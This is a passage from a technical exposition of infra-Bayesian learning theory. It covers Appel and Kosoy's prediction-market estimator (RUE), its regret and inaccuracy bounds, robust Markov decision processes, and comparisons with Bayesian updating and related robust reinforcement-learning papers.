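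The prediction lies closer to the credal sets of rich bettors than to those of poor ones, and the last term shifts it slightly towards low rewards. The expression is convex in ν, so standard optimisation methods can find its minimum.

The learner then plays an action a and observes an outcome o. Let μ_B be the member of M_B(a) closest to ν. RUE multiplies the wealth of each hypothesis's bettor, and of the uniform bettor, by

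$$\sqrt{\frac{\mu_B(o)}{\nu(o)}}+D_H^2(\nu,\mu_B),$$

and the pessimist's wealth by 1 + κ(predicted reward − actual reward).

If the prediction lies in a bettor's credal set, then μ_B = ν and the factor is 1 for every outcome, so the bettor in effect doesn't bet.

Each bet is fair at the market's prices, because the factor averages 1 if the outcome is drawn from ν. But an adversary can pick outcomes in some other way, so RUE needs the stronger property that total wealth stays the same *whatever* the outcome. This property holds because ν is chosen to minimize the expression above. At a minimum inside the set of distributions, the first-order effect of moving ν towards or away from any outcome o is zero. Appel and Kosoy show that this effect equals the bettors' combined profit if o occurs, so that profit is also zero.

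The argument requires every outcome to have a positive price, which the uniform bettor's term guarantees. If an outcome had a price of zero, moving a tiny probability η onto it would reduce that term by order √η and raise the other terms by at most order η, so a distribution with a zero price can't be the minimizer.

### One round with two hypotheses

Suppose a single arm wins (reward 1) or loses (reward 0) in each of 100 rounds, so κ is about 0.083. Under one hypothesis, the arm wins with probability at least 0.7, and under the other, with probability at most 0.4. Each hypothesis has one bettor, which starts with 0.25, and the pessimist starts with 0.5, ignoring the uniform bettor's tiny share.

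Without the pessimist, the predicted chance of a win would be about 0.552, roughly halfway between the two sets. The pessimist lowers it to about 0.510. The nearest value to this prediction is 0.7 in one set, at a squared Hellinger distance of 0.019, and 0.4 in the other, at a distance of 0.006.

| Bettor | Wealth before | Factor for a win | Wealth after a win | Factor for a loss | Wealth after a loss |
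|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "At least 0.7" | 0.2500 | 1.190 | 0.2975 | 0.802 | 0.2005 |
| "At most 0.4" | 0.2500 | 0.891 | 0.2229 | 1.113 | 0.2783 |
| Pessimist | 0.5000 | 0.959 | 0.4796 | 1.042 | 0.5212 |
| Total | 1.0000 | | 1.0000 | | 1.0000 |

Now suppose the arm wins 90% of the time in a much longer game. The "at most 0.4" bettor loses nearly everything, and the prediction rises to just below 0.7. It stops there because above 0.7 the "at least 0.7" bettor no longer bets, while the pessimist still pulls the prediction down. If those two bettors had equal wealth and nobody else had any, the prediction would be about 0.697 in a game of 10,000 rounds. RUE never learns the 90% win rate, because neither hypothesis requires a prediction above 0.7.

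### Why the errors cannot continue

Suppose hypothesis M is true, so that nature's distribution θ lies in M(a) on every round. Since M(a) is convex and μ_B is its closest point to ν, moving from μ_B towards θ cannot reduce the distance to ν. Appel and Kosoy derive from this that

$$\mathbb E_{o\sim\theta}\left[\sqrt{\frac{\nu(o)}{\mu_B(o)}}\right]\le\mathbb E_{o\sim\mu_B}\left[\sqrt{\frac{\nu(o)}{\mu_B(o)}}\right]=1-D_H^2\big(\nu\to M(a)\big).$$

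The left-hand side is at least the expected factor by which the reciprocal of the bettor's wealth changes. So on every round, this reciprocal shrinks in expectation by at least a fraction D_H², whichever permitted distribution nature chooses. But it starts at 2|𝓗| and cannot fall below 1, because no bettor can hold more than the market's total wealth.

In the two-hypothesis example, the reciprocal starts at 4. If "at least 0.7" is true, the prediction must move away from 0.510 within 72 rounds. Otherwise the expected reciprocal would fall by at least 1.9% per round and drop below 1, which is impossible.

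To get a bound that holds with high probability, multiply the reciprocal by the exponential of all the squared distances so far. The product never increases in expectation, so the probability that it ends above 2|𝓗|/δ is at most δ. Since the reciprocal is at least 1, the sum of the distances is then at most ln(2|𝓗|/δ). (Appel and Kosoy take this step with a lemma from Foster and colleagues.)

The pessimist's wealth similarly limits how much the predicted rewards can exceed the actual ones in total. The pessimist starts with about half the wealth, so it can at most double its money. Because its stake κ is small, doubling would require a total overestimate of roughly ln 2/κ. A correction for the curvature of the logarithm adds κT. Setting κ = √(ln 2/T) makes the two terms equal and gives a limit of 2√(T ln 2). A larger stake would increase the correction, while a smaller one would let overestimates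 continue for longer before the pessimist doubled its money.

### Theorem 2

With this starting distribution of wealth, Appel and Kosoy's Theorem 2 gives

$$\beta\le\ln\frac{2|\mathcal H|}{\delta},\qquad \alpha\le\sqrt T\left(2\sqrt{\ln 2}+\sqrt{2\ln\frac1\delta}\right).$$

The second term in α accounts for random noise in the rewards. Strictly, the bound on α holds for T > 2 and in the limit where the uniform bettor's starting wealth goes to zero, but a small starting wealth such as 0.001 makes only a slight difference to the constants.

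The inaccuracy bound doesn't grow with T. For 1,000 hypotheses and δ = 0.01, it is about 12.2. Each time RUE predicts 0.5 when the probability is at least 0.6 under the true hypothesis, it adds at least about 0.005 to the total inaccuracy, so it can make an error of that size on at most about 2,400 rounds. With a million hypotheses, the bound rises only to about 19.1.

The optimism bound grows with T, but slowly enough to exclude persistent overestimates. With δ = 0.05, it is about 411 after 10,000 rounds, whereas a constant overestimate of 0.1 per round would total 1,000. The proof doesn't assume that any hypothesis is true, so the bound also holds when every hypothesis in the learner's class is false.

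β depends on the number of hypotheses, and the number of environments consistent with each one doesn't matter. The copy example shows why. Suppose the market gives each of the four pairs a price of ¼. The copy bettor's wealth grows by a factor of about 1.71 if the outcome is 00, and by the same factor if it is 11. The bettor therefore profits from any sequence of copied pairs without having to guess which one nature will produce. Over T rounds there are 2^T such sequences, and the logarithm of that number is 0.69T. An estimator that had to identify the sequence could not keep a bound of that kind from growing in proportion to T.

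The inaccuracy bound holds for every true hypothesis, so if "at least 0.7" and "at most 0.8" are both true, most predictions must come close to satisfying both. However, the bound averages over the learner's choice of actions, so predictions for actions the learner rarely plays can stay wrong. E2D deals with this when it chooses which actions to try.

### Comparison with Bayes' rule

Like RUE, a Bayesian with single-valued hypotheses starts with a weight for each one, predicts a compromise among them, and reweights them after each outcome. Bayes' rule can also be described as a market in which a hypothesis's wealth changes by the factor μ_B(o)/ν(o), where the price ν is the wealth-weighted average of the hypotheses' predictions. The starting wealth in RUE works like a prior, since a hypothesis with a larger starting share has a smaller bound on its inaccuracy. RUE's update differs from Bayes'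 rule in three ways.

First, it uses the square root of the likelihood ratio. If the two hypotheses in the example had equal prior weights and set the chance of a win at exactly 0.7 and 0.4, one win would change their weights to 0.64 and 0.36 under Bayes' rule. In RUE, the two bettors' shares of their combined wealth would become 0.57 and 0.43, so one outcome shifts the log-odds about half as far.

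Second, the update adds the squared distance to the ratio. A Bayesian permanently rejects a hypothesis that gave the observed outcome zero probability. Under this update, when the four pairs are equally priced, the copy bettor loses about 71% of its wealth on an outcome of 01 but is not eliminated.

The third difference is specific to credal sets, which have no single likelihood. RUE instead uses the likelihood of the set's member closest to the current prediction. That member changes with the prediction, so no fixed probability distribution over histories describes a hypothesis's bettor. An ordinary Bayesian would need a prior over particular environments, and its posterior can fail on adversarial data.

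Algorithms for single-valued hypotheses can also use the square root. *Tempered aggregation*, from *Unified Algorithms for RL with Decision-Estimation Coefficients* (Chen and colleagues, 2022), reduces the effect of each likelihood on such hypotheses. *Instance-Optimality in Interactive Decision Making* (Wagenmaker and Foster, 2023) uses a version that multiplies each weight by the square root of the likelihood. On Appel and Kosoy's scale, this version's inaccuracy is at most ln(|𝓗|/δ). RUE's bound is larger by just ln 2, because RUE gives half the initial wealth to the pessimist.

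Appel and Kosoy describe RUE's inaccuracy bound as close to the one for Bayesian updating in the classical case. On their scale, the corresponding bound from Foster and colleagues for a Bayesian mixture is ½ ln|𝓗| + ln(1/δ). For 1,000 hypotheses and δ = 0.01, that is about 8.1, compared with 12.2 for RUE. Unlike RUE's bound, the Bayesian bound assumes realizability.

### Earlier markets and Garrabrant induction

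Kosoy's 2017 paper already used a market to forecast with sets of distributions. The market's prices leave the gamblers as a group with no net profit, so no single gambler can make an unlimited profit. Kosoy proves that the forecasts almost surely converge to every true set in a countable class. The theorem covers forecasts of the whole future sequence, whereas RUE predicts only the outcome of the current round. But the theorem gives no rate of convergence, while RUE has finite bounds, which make a regret bound possible. Kosoy also uses a fixed-point theorem to show that suitable prices exist, but it gives no practical way to calculate them.

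Both markets draw on two older ideas, defensive forecasting and Garrabrant induction (also called logical induction). Defensive forecasting chooses probabilities so that a bettor can't profit from them. Garrabrant induction assigns probabilities to logical statements that a reasoner has not yet proved or refuted. It treats each statement as a share worth $1 if the statement is true, and sets prices that no efficiently computable trading strategy can exploit for unlimited profit at limited risk.

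RUE claims to establish a tight connection between infra-Bayesianism and Garrabrant induction, because its learner forms beliefs through a market of this kind and then uses E2D to act on them. The connection is clear in the method, but RUE predicts random outcomes rather than the truth of logical statements, and its bettors follow simple fixed formulas rather than arbitrary trading strategies. RUE suggests that a fuller treatment of logical uncertainty would also need metacognition, meaning reasoning about one's own reasoning.

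### Infinitely many hypotheses

Theorem 2 gives no bound for an infinite class, since ln|𝓗| is then infinite. The usual remedy is to pick finitely many hypotheses such that every hypothesis in the class is within some small distance ρ of one of them. The smallest number of hypotheses that suffices is the covering number N(𝓗, ρ). Here the distance between two hypotheses is the largest Hellinger distance between their credal sets, in either direction, over all actions.

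However, a hypothesis close to a true one may be false. Suppose "at least 0.69" is true and the nearest hypothesis in the finite set is "at least 0.7". If the probability of a win is always 0.69, the second hypothesis is false, and its bettor is not guaranteed a profit.

Appel and Kosoy solve this by "fattening" each selected hypothesis N. For each action a, the fattened hypothesis contains every distribution within ρ of N(a). With ρ = 0.02, "at least 0.7" becomes roughly "at least 0.674", which is true whenever "at least 0.69" is. Fattening the hypothesis nearest to a true one always produces a true hypothesis, so RUE can run on the fattened hypotheses and keep its guarantees. The method also works if the original hypotheses are single-valued, but the fattened ones are then sets. The classical proof has no such step.

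Fattening makes the predictions less precise, and their Proposition 5 includes the cost. If the number of possible outcomes is finite, then

$$\beta\le\min_{\rho>0}\left(2\ln\frac{2N(\mathcal H,\rho)}{\delta}+8T\rho^2\right),$$

and the bound on α doesn't change. The term 8Tρ² arises because a prediction that satisfies the fattened hypothesis can still be up to 2ρ away from the true one. Squaring this distance gives 4ρ², and splitting the total error into two parts doubles both. A smaller ρ reduces this cost but requires more bettors.

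To simplify the bound, Appel and Kosoy use the Minkowski–Bouligand dimension, which measures how quickly the covering number grows as ρ shrinks. Their printed definition divides N(𝓗, ρ) itself by ln(1/ρ), which must be a misprint. For a class with one parameter, the covering number typically grows like 1/ρ. The printed ratio is then about 22 at ρ = 0.01 and about 1,090 at ρ = 0.0001, and it goes to infinity. The standard definition takes the logarithm of the covering number:

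$$\mathrm{MB}(\mathcal H)=\limsup_{\rho\to0}\frac{\ln N(\mathcal H,\rho)}{\ln(1/\rho)}.$$

This gives a dimension of 1 for the same class. The rest of the paper also requires the logarithm. For linear bandits, Appel and Kosoy show that the covering number is at most

$$\left(\frac{4(1/S+1)\,R\,D_Z}{\rho^2}+1\right)^{D_Z},$$

and conclude that the dimension is at most 2D_Z. That conclusion follows from the corrected definition but not from the printed one. Their later results are unaffected, because they use the logarithm when they apply the dimension to Proposition 5.

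With ρ = 1/√T, fattening adds 8 in total, and β is of order MB(𝓗) ln T + ln(1/δ). For linear bandits, this gives the D_Z ln T used in the previous section's regret bound. The classical rate is similar. Foster and colleagues give an estimation error of order d, up to logarithmic factors, for classes with d parameters.

Estimation can still be possible when the dimension is infinite. If ln N(𝓗, ρ) grows like ρ^(−k), the best choice of ρ makes β of order T^(k/(k+2)), which grows more slowly than T. For k = 2, β is of order √T, and if the fuzzy DEC shrinks in proportion to its radius, E2D's regret is at most of order T^(3/4). A class this large can therefore be learnable, but Proposition 5 no longer gives the √T rate.

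## Learning robust Markov decision processes over repeated episodes

Unlike in a bandit problem, actions in many decision problems affect which actions are worth taking next. The standard model for such problems is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each step, the learner sees the current state and picks an action, which together determine the probability distribution of the reward and next state. A robust Markov decision process (RMDP) replaces this distribution with a credal set, and nature may pick a different member of the set each time.

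### An episode as one round

Appel and Kosoy study episodes of H steps, with S states and A actions. An RMDP 𝕄 assigns a credal set 𝕄(h,s,a) to each step h, state s and action a. Nature's behaviour during an episode is a "selection" σ, a rule that maps the episode's history so far, including the learner's latest action, to a distribution in 𝕄(h,s,a).

Suppose an episode is a three-day rental of a machine. A working machine yields a reward of 0.3 a day if the learner runs it fast and 0.2 if it runs it slowly. Running the machine fast breaks it overnight with a probability anywhere from 0 to 0.5, and running it slowly does so with a probability from 0 to 0.1. The exact probability may depend on the humidity or anything else the learner can't model. A broken machine yields nothing for the rest of the rental, but the next episode starts with a new one.

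One can find the best guarantee by working backwards:

| Day | Guarantee from running fast | Guarantee from running slowly |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.45 | 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.47 |
| 1 | 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.47 = 0.535 | 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.47 = 0.623 |

The learner should run the machine slowly for two days and fast on the last. The maximin value is 0.623 per episode.

To fit RMDPs into the repeated game, Appel and Kosoy treat a whole episode as one round. The learner's "action" for the round is a policy π, which gives the probability of each action at every step and state. The "outcome" is the trajectory, the full list of states, actions and rewards. The credal set for π contains every distribution over trajectories that some selection can produce:

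$$M(\pi)=\{\sigma\bowtie\pi : \sigma\models\mathbb M\}.$$

T is now the number of episodes. This translation alone doesn't give a useful bound, because there are A^(HS) deterministic policies. With two actions, ten states and ten steps, a learner that treated each policy as a separate arm would have 2^100 arms.

An RMDP is also a zero-sum stochastic game, or Markov game, in which the learner picks actions and an opponent picks distributions from the credal sets. The opponent moves second, since its choice may depend on the learner's latest action. A regret bound for RMDPs may therefore give a weaker guarantee when applied to a game with simultaneous moves. In matching pennies, for example, a learner that tosses its coin wins half the time whatever the opponent does, but it is guaranteed no wins if the opponent can see the coin before moving. A regret bound for simultaneous games does cover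 RMDPs, because an opponent in a simultaneous game can decide in advance how to respond to each action.

### Why the best policy in hindsight is out of reach

Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games*, studied simultaneous games in which the learner sees the states and its own rewards but not the opponent's actions. They prove that every algorithm's hindsight regret over T episodes can be at least of order

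$$\min\{\sqrt{2^H T},\ T\}.$$

The proof uses a kind of combination lock. At each step, the state shows a bit, 0 or 1, and the learner presses one of two buttons. A secret bit for that step determines whether the correct button is the one that matches the shown bit or the other one. The secret bits stay the same in every episode. The learner gets a high reward at the end only if all H presses were correct.

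The opponent makes the next bit shown a fair coin flip whether the last press was right or wrong, so the learner gets no feedback before the end of the episode and has to guess all H secret bits at once. This is as hard as a bandit with 2^H arms, only one of which is good. With H = 30, regret grows in proportion to T for about a billion episodes. The game needs at most two states per step, two actions for the learner and four for the opponent. The bound also holds for learners whose policies depend on the whole history.

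The best fixed policy in hindsight opens the lock every time, which is why hindsight regret is so high. The maximin benchmark doesn't include this reward, because the last state doesn't record whether the earlier presses were correct. The same final state and action can follow either a correct sequence or a failed one, so an RMDP is true of this environment only if it allows the low reward in both cases. Therefore, no true RMDP guarantees the high reward.

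### Learning values without a model

Tian and co-authors also give an algorithm, V-ol, with low regret against the maximin value. If the learner can't see the opponent's actions, it can't learn how they affect the transitions, even from unlimited data. V-ol therefore doesn't estimate transitions. It keeps one number V_h(s) for each step and state, which estimates the reward still to come in the episode, and a probability for each action there. On each visit to state s at step h:

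1. The learner draws an action from its current probabilities.
2. It observes the reward r and the next state s′.
3. It moves V_h(s) towards r + V_{h+1}(s′) plus a bonus, which is larger for states with few visits.
4. It charges the action a loss of H − r − V_{h+1}(s′) and updates the probabilities, as an algorithm for adversarial bandits would.

The bonus keeps the estimates above the maximin value with high probability, so the learner is optimistic. On the t-th visit, the new observation gets a weight of (GH + 1)/(GH + t), where G ≥ 1 is a parameter. A larger G gives more weight to recent visits. With high probability, regret is at most of order

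$$\sqrt{GH^5SAT}+\frac{HT}{G}+H^2S,$$

up to logarithms. The first term grows with G because the learner averages over fewer visits, which makes its estimates noisier. The second comes from a small amount of overcounting. A single visit can enter later averages with a total weight of up to 1 + 1/(GH). The excess multiplies a value of up to H, which costs up to 1/G per step.

An earlier version of the algorithm, designed for training both players together, has G = 1, and this bound is then linear in T. Choosing G to balance the first two terms gives

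$$\tilde O\big(H^2(SAT^2)^{1/3}+H^2S\big)\qquad\text{for } T\ge H^3SA.$$

The bound doesn't depend on the number of actions available to the opponent, so it doesn't get worse when nature has many distributions to choose from. The algorithm is also fast, because each step updates only one value and one row of action probabilities.

The algorithm can do better than this bound guarantees. Tian and colleagues prove that the learner's expected rewards fall short of its optimistic estimates by an amount that grows more slowly than T. If the opponent is persistently weak, these estimates can exceed the maximin value by a constant amount per episode, and the learner collects most of this surplus.

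### A square-root bound

Appel and Kosoy's Corollary 3 improves the dependence on T. It says that some algorithm has regret of at most

$$\tilde O\big(H\sqrt{S^3AT}\big)$$

on every "1-bounded" RMDP. An RMDP is 1-bounded if nature has a selection that keeps the expected reward for the rest of the episode at or below 1 from every step, state and action, whatever the learner's policy. This doesn't cap the rewards nature may actually pay. An episode that can pay 10 may still be 1-bounded, provided that nature could also have held it to 1. The maximin value is then at most 1, and since rewards are never negative, one episode adds at most 1 to the expected regret.

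The algorithm is again E2D, but here it measures the estimator's error step by step. If M̄ is the estimate, the loss for policy π is

$$\mathbb E_{\bar M(\pi)}\left[\sum_{h=0}^{H}D_H^2\big(\bar M(\pi)(r_h,s_{h+1}\mid s_h,a_h)\to\mathbb M(h,s_h,a_h)\big)\right],$$

where step 0 is the draw of the starting state. Before comparing distributions, Appel and Kosoy replace each reward between 0 and 1 by a coin flip with the same mean, so only the mean reward matters. An error in a state counts in proportion to how often the estimate predicts that the policy will reach it.

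With this loss, Theorem 4 bounds the modified DEC by

$$2\sqrt{2(HSA+1)}\;\varepsilon.$$

The proof treats each combination of step and state as a small bandit problem with A arms. Let γ be the weight on information, as in the offset DEC, and let P be the predicted probability that the policy reaches the state at that step. The loss in that bandit problem is at most 2A/(γP). This bound is high for rarely visited states, since a policy that seldom reaches a state gives little information about it. But the learner incurs the loss only when it reaches the state, so each problem contributes at most P × 2A/(γP) = 2A/γ. The HS bandit problems and the starting step add up to 2(HSA + 1)/γ. Adding γε² and choosing the best γ gives the theorem.

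The learner can't solve these bandit problems one after another, because the right action probabilities in a state depend on how often the learner reaches it, which depends on the action probabilities in earlier states. Those earlier probabilities depend on the values of later states. Appel and Kosoy use Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to show that some policy satisfies all the conditions almost exactly at once, but their proof doesn't provide a fast way to find it.

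The proof adds the exploration costs to the predicted rewards as bonuses, which can push a state's value too high, so it caps values at 1. The cap is valid because, from any state, nature can keep the total reward over the rest of the episode to at most 1. This step is where the argument needs 1-boundedness.

### Halfspaces in place of arbitrary sets

The estimator faces a harder problem, because a convex set of distributions can have any convex shape, and no finite list of numbers describes them all. Appel and Kosoy avoid having to learn the shape by replacing each RMDP with a simpler surrogate. For each step and state, the surrogate names one recommended action, a function f from next states to [0,1], and a constant c. Its only constraint is that, if the learner takes the recommended action, then

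$$\mathbb E[r+f(s')]\ge c.$$

It allows anything after the other actions. Appel and Kosoy call this a partial halfspace RMDP.

For the rented machine, the surrogate recommends running slowly on day 1. The function f is 0.47 if the machine is working the next morning and 0 if it is broken, and c = 0.623. The constraint is therefore

$$\mathbb E[r]+0.47\cdot\mathbb P(\text{still working})\ge0.623.$$

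On day 2, the surrogate again recommends running slowly, with f = 0.3 for a working machine and c = 0.47. On day 3, it recommends running fast and requires an expected reward of at least 0.3.

These constraints hold whenever the original RMDP is true, because each value of c is the original worst case. They also guarantee the same total as the original. A working machine is worth at least 0.3 on day 3, which makes it worth at least 0.47 on day 2 and 0.623 on day 1. The surrogate doesn't contain the range of breakdown probabilities, so it would even allow a machine that breaks down more often than that range permits, as long as higher rewards made up for it.

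The same construction works for any 1-bounded RMDP, where f is the maximin value of the next state and c is the maximin value of the current state. So a learner with low regret on every 1-bounded surrogate also has low regret on every 1-bounded RMDP.

### Estimating the surrogates

The estimator is a prediction market, like RUE, but each bettor covers only a small part of a hypothesis. A "fragment" bettor bets on one halfspace for one step, state and action. It profits if the halfspace is true and the market's predictions violate it when the learner takes that action in that state at that step.

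The loss counts errors in the states that the estimate predicts the learner will visit. But an estimate could predict frequent visits to a state that the learner never reaches, and fragment bettors could not correct its errors there. The market therefore includes "calibration" bettors, which profit if the learner visits such a state less often than predicted. It also has a pessimistic bettor and uniform bettors, which serve the same purposes as in RUE.

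The bettors' halfspaces come from a finite grid. Each halfspace needs about S numbers, one for each possible next state, so the logarithm of the number of bettors is of order S ln T, plus smaller terms. Errors of about this size can build up separately in each of the HS combinations of step and state. Theorem 5 accordingly gives

$$\beta=O\Big(HS^2\ln T+HS\ln\frac{HSAT}{\delta}\Big),\qquad \alpha=O\Big(H\sqrt T\,\ln\frac1\delta\Big).$$

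E2D's regret is at most of order T times the DEC at radius √(β/T), plus α and 2Tδ. Without constants and logarithms, the main term is

$$T\cdot\sqrt{HSA}\cdot\sqrt{\frac{HS^2}{T}}=H\sqrt{S^3AT}.$$

If δ = 1/√T, the terms from α and δ are no larger than this. The three factors of S under the root come from exploring S states, estimating a halfspace in each state, and needing S numbers to define each halfspace.

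The hypothesis class contains every 1-bounded RMDP, including one that rules out breakdowns and has a maximin value of 0.9. If the machine never breaks down, that RMDP is true, so the learner must eventually earn nearly 0.9 per episode, even without being told that the machine is reliable. If the machine breaks down unpredictably in some episodes, that RMDP is false and the benchmark is lower.

### Why halfspaces are learnable here

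In the search for a cap on a high-dimensional ball, the learner had a continuum of arms, and halfspace hypotheses ruled out √T regret. In an RMDP, the learner has only A actions in each of S states, so it can try them all, and the regret bound grows with both S and A.

The cap search doesn't contradict the new bound. Written as a single-step RMDP, the cap search would need about one action for each possible position of the cap, and the lower-bound argument used at least 2T positions. With A = 2T, even √(AT) exceeds T, so Appel and Kosoy's bound would be uninformative.

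The number of policies is also infinite, but when two policies take the same action in the same state, the outcome is evidence about both. Evidence can't be shared this way for hindsight regret in the combination lock, because the reward depends on the whole sequence of presses.

### The two bounds compared

Tian and colleagues' T^(2/3) bound allows a reward of up to 1 per step, so an episode's total reward can reach H, whereas the √T bound is scaled so that an episode's maximin value is at most 1. For a fair comparison, we can restrict each step's reward to between 0 and 1/H, which reduces the T^(2/3) bound by a factor of H, to H(SAT²)^(1/3). The table shows both bounds per episode, without constants and logarithms, for H = 10, S = 10 and A = 5.

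| Episodes | Tian and colleagues | Appel and Kosoy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.37 | 0.71 |
| 1 billion | 0.037 | 0.022 |

On the original scale of up to 1 per step, the values for Tian and colleagues would be 3.7 and 0.37 out of a possible 10.

The √T bound becomes better only after about S⁷A episodes, regardless of H. That is 50 million episodes in this example and 5 × 10¹⁴ with 100 states. For problems of moderate size, the older bound may give the stronger guarantee for as long as anyone would run the learner. Constants and logarithmic factors could raise or lower this threshold.

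The older algorithm is also much easier to run. With a million episodes and the same H and S, the grid in Appel and Kosoy's estimator has more than 10³¹ possible choices for the function f alone, and their algorithm must also find the fixed-point policy in each episode.

### What other robust learners assume

Earlier work had already achieved √T regret against the maximin value, under the stronger assumption that the learner sees the opponent's actions. Tian and colleagues translate the bound of Xie and colleagues (2020) as

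$$\tilde O\big(\sqrt{H^4S^3A^3B^3T}\big),$$

where B is the number of actions available to the opponent. With several opponents, B is the number of their joint actions and grows exponentially. In an RMDP, seeing the opponent's action would mean seeing which distribution nature chose. The person renting the machine would have to learn each night's probability of a breakdown, rather than just whether the machine broke down. Appel and Kosoy call this an unnatural assumption for their purposes.

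Lim, Xu and Mannor (2013) let the learner interact with an actual RMDP, as Appel and Kosoy do. However, each credal set in their setting is either a single distribution or a set that the learner knows in advance. The learner has to find out which parts of the environment are adversarial, but not what the adversary can do.

Most work on learning RMDPs, including a 2022 paper by Dong and colleagues, addresses a different problem. The learner trains in a "nominal" environment, such as a simulator, which follows one fixed MDP. It then has to perform well in any environment within a given distance of the nominal one. *ORVIT* (2025) is a clear example. The learner interacts with the nominal environment, and the regret for each episode is the gap between the best robust value and the robust value of the policy it used. (The robust value of a policy is its expected reward in the worst environment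 within the allowed distance.)

This regret is different from reward lost during training. Suppose a simulated machine breaks down with a fixed probability of 0.25 when the learner runs it fast. A learner that runs it fast may earn a lot in the simulator and still have high regret, because real machines may break down more often. However, the training data are never adversarial, so the learner can estimate the nominal MDP by ordinary averaging.

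Several recent papers use a robust value as their benchmark:

- *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction* (2025) proves a bound that grows like √T. It contains the factor 1 + βe^(H/β)√S, where β is a parameter of the robust value. With ten steps and ten states, the factor is about 87 for β = 10 but about 70,000 for β = 1.
- *Distributionally Robust Online Markov Game with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) reports a result by Liu, Wang and Xu (2024) for models with d linear features and uncertainty sets of size σ. Their regret bound is of order dH·min(1/σ, H)√T, which is √H above their lower bound. It assumes full data coverage. Some such assumption is natural when the training data come from a nominal model, which may rarely visit the states that matter most in the worst case.
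- *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2025) splits robust regret into the cost of exploration and the error in estimating worst-case values. A "robust BE dimension" of the class of value functions controls the exploration term, so the analysis isn't restricted to small tables of states.
- *Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games* (2026) studies several agents that collect data by interacting with the environment, with one algorithm choosing all their policies. Regret compares each agent's robust value with that of its best response to the other agents' policies, and counts the agent with the largest total shortfall.

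None of these papers answers the main computational question Appel and Kosoy left open in 2025: whether a polynomial-time algorithm can achieve regret of √T times a polynomial in H, S and A. They use uncertainty sets of a prescribed form or a different benchmark, while Appel and Kosoy's learner must handle unknown sets and adversarial data. The known algorithms for that problem are a fast one with T^(2/3) regret and a slow one with √T regret.

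### Traps

A trap is a mistake that the learner can never undo. Suppose the learner's first press of one of two buttons decides its reward on every later step. Under one hypothesis, the left button leads to a reward of 1 per step and the right button to 0. Under the other, the buttons are swapped. If the learner presses left with probability p, its regret over n steps is (1 − p)n under the first hypothesis and pn under the second. The larger of the two is at least n/2, so no algorithm can have sublinear regret under both hypotheses. The example doesn't involve credal sets, so classical learners have this problem too.

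Episodes limit how much the learner can lose from one mistake. If it breaks the rented machine on the first day, it loses at most the rest of that rental, and it can use what it has learned on the next machine. In a 1-bounded RMDP, the learner loses at most 1 in a ruined episode.

Each hypothesis includes the resets, so it is true only if its guarantees hold in every episode, whatever the learner did in earlier ones. Suppose running a machine too hard could burn down the rental shop and end all future rentals. The RMDP with a maximin value of 0.623 would then be false, since it requires a working machine at the start of every episode. The regret bound would still hold for weaker hypotheses that allow for the fire, but these might guarantee almost nothing.

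Results for learning without resets usually assume there are no traps. Tian and colleagues note that several earlier methods for learning Markov games apply only to "communicating" games, where, roughly, the players can always get from any state to any other. In such a game, players who make a mistake lose only the time it takes to get back.

*Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) considers a single unending run and compares the learner with the best long-run average reward. It defines regret separately for each possible transition rule, which stays fixed during the run, and counts a policy as online learning if its expected regret grows more slowly than the number of steps. A policy that meets this condition for every rule in a set also achieves at least the set's maximin average. But the definition doesn't specify a rate of regret growth, and the two-button example shows that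 for some sets no such policy exists.

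## The bound a Bayesian agent inherits, and the one it does not

The regret bounds so far are for learners that treat a credal set as a range of things nature might do, without assigning probabilities to them. A Bayesian agent would replace each credal set with a prior over the environments consistent with it, then choose the policy with the highest expected reward. Every bound in the previous sections also holds for this agent on average over its prior, but in general not in the worst case.

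### The proposal and the replies

In *14*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, Filan (2022) and Kosoy discussed a sequence of bits in which an agent has a hypothesis about the even bits and knows nothing about the odd ones. Filan asked what one would lose by averaging over the convex set of possibilities. Kosoy replied that it is unclear what such an average means in an infinite-dimensional space, but called this a technicality. Kosoy's more serious objection was that any average leads back to the Bayesian setting, where guarantees usually cover only environments that match the prior, rather than any environment in the credal set.

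"Match" here means absolute continuity, so any event with prior probability zero must also have probability zero in the environment. Filan suggested a prior that treats the odd bits as fair coin flips when only a third of them are ones. Over an infinite sequence, that prior gives probability zero to a long-run frequency of one third. Over a finite horizon the formal problem disappears, because every sequence of n odd bits has prior probability 2⁻ⁿ. But for 1,000 bits that is about 10⁻³⁰¹, and a guarantee that holds on average over the prior is very weak in an environment with so little prior weight.

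Others object to the choice of prior itself. adamShimi (2021), in *Infra-Bayesianism Unwrapped*, says the theory assumes Knightian uncertainty, where one knows the possible worlds but not their probabilities. With no distribution to average over, a meaningful guarantee has to cover the worst case. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* adds that, because of no-free-lunch theorems, an agent can't give all environments equal prior probability, or even consider them all possible.

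There is a good case for averaging, which Filan asked about but didn't defend. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* considers agents that know their actions don't affect their observations. If at least one hypothesis in the prior gives every finite sequence of observations some chance, a Bayes-optimal agent never picks an action that does worse than some other action under every possible observation. A regret bound doesn't ensure this. The learner that retired early to the safe arm had no regret against "at least 0.7", although it gave up 200 in expected reward. A Bayesian agent that was sure the uncertain arm would always pay at least 0.7, regardless of the agent's actions, would never retire to an arm that pays 0.5.

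### A prior over pairs

To compare this agent with a robust learner, we need a prior ρ over pairs (M, θ), where the environment θ is consistent with the hypothesis M. The agent's average regret is

$$\mathrm{BR}(\pi,\rho)=\mathbb E_{(M,\theta)\sim\rho}\Big[T\max f^M-\mathbb E_{\theta\bowtie\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^T r(a_t,o_t)\Big]\Big].$$

Only θ affects the rewards, so a prior over θ alone would be enough to choose actions, but not to define regret, because hypotheses with different maximin values can be true of the same environment.

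The benchmark does not depend on the policy, so the policy with the highest expected reward also has the lowest average regret. The agent doesn't have to know which hypothesis we pair with each environment, so we can choose the strongest hypothesis that is true of that environment.

For example, suppose the agent thinks it equally likely that the uncertain arm yields 0.7 throughout or 0.9 throughout. If the class contains "at least 0.7" and "at least 0.85", the strongest benchmarks over 1,000 rounds are 700 and 850 respectively, which average 775. The agent always plays the uncertain arm and expects to earn 800, so its average regret is −25.

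### Every upper bound holds on average

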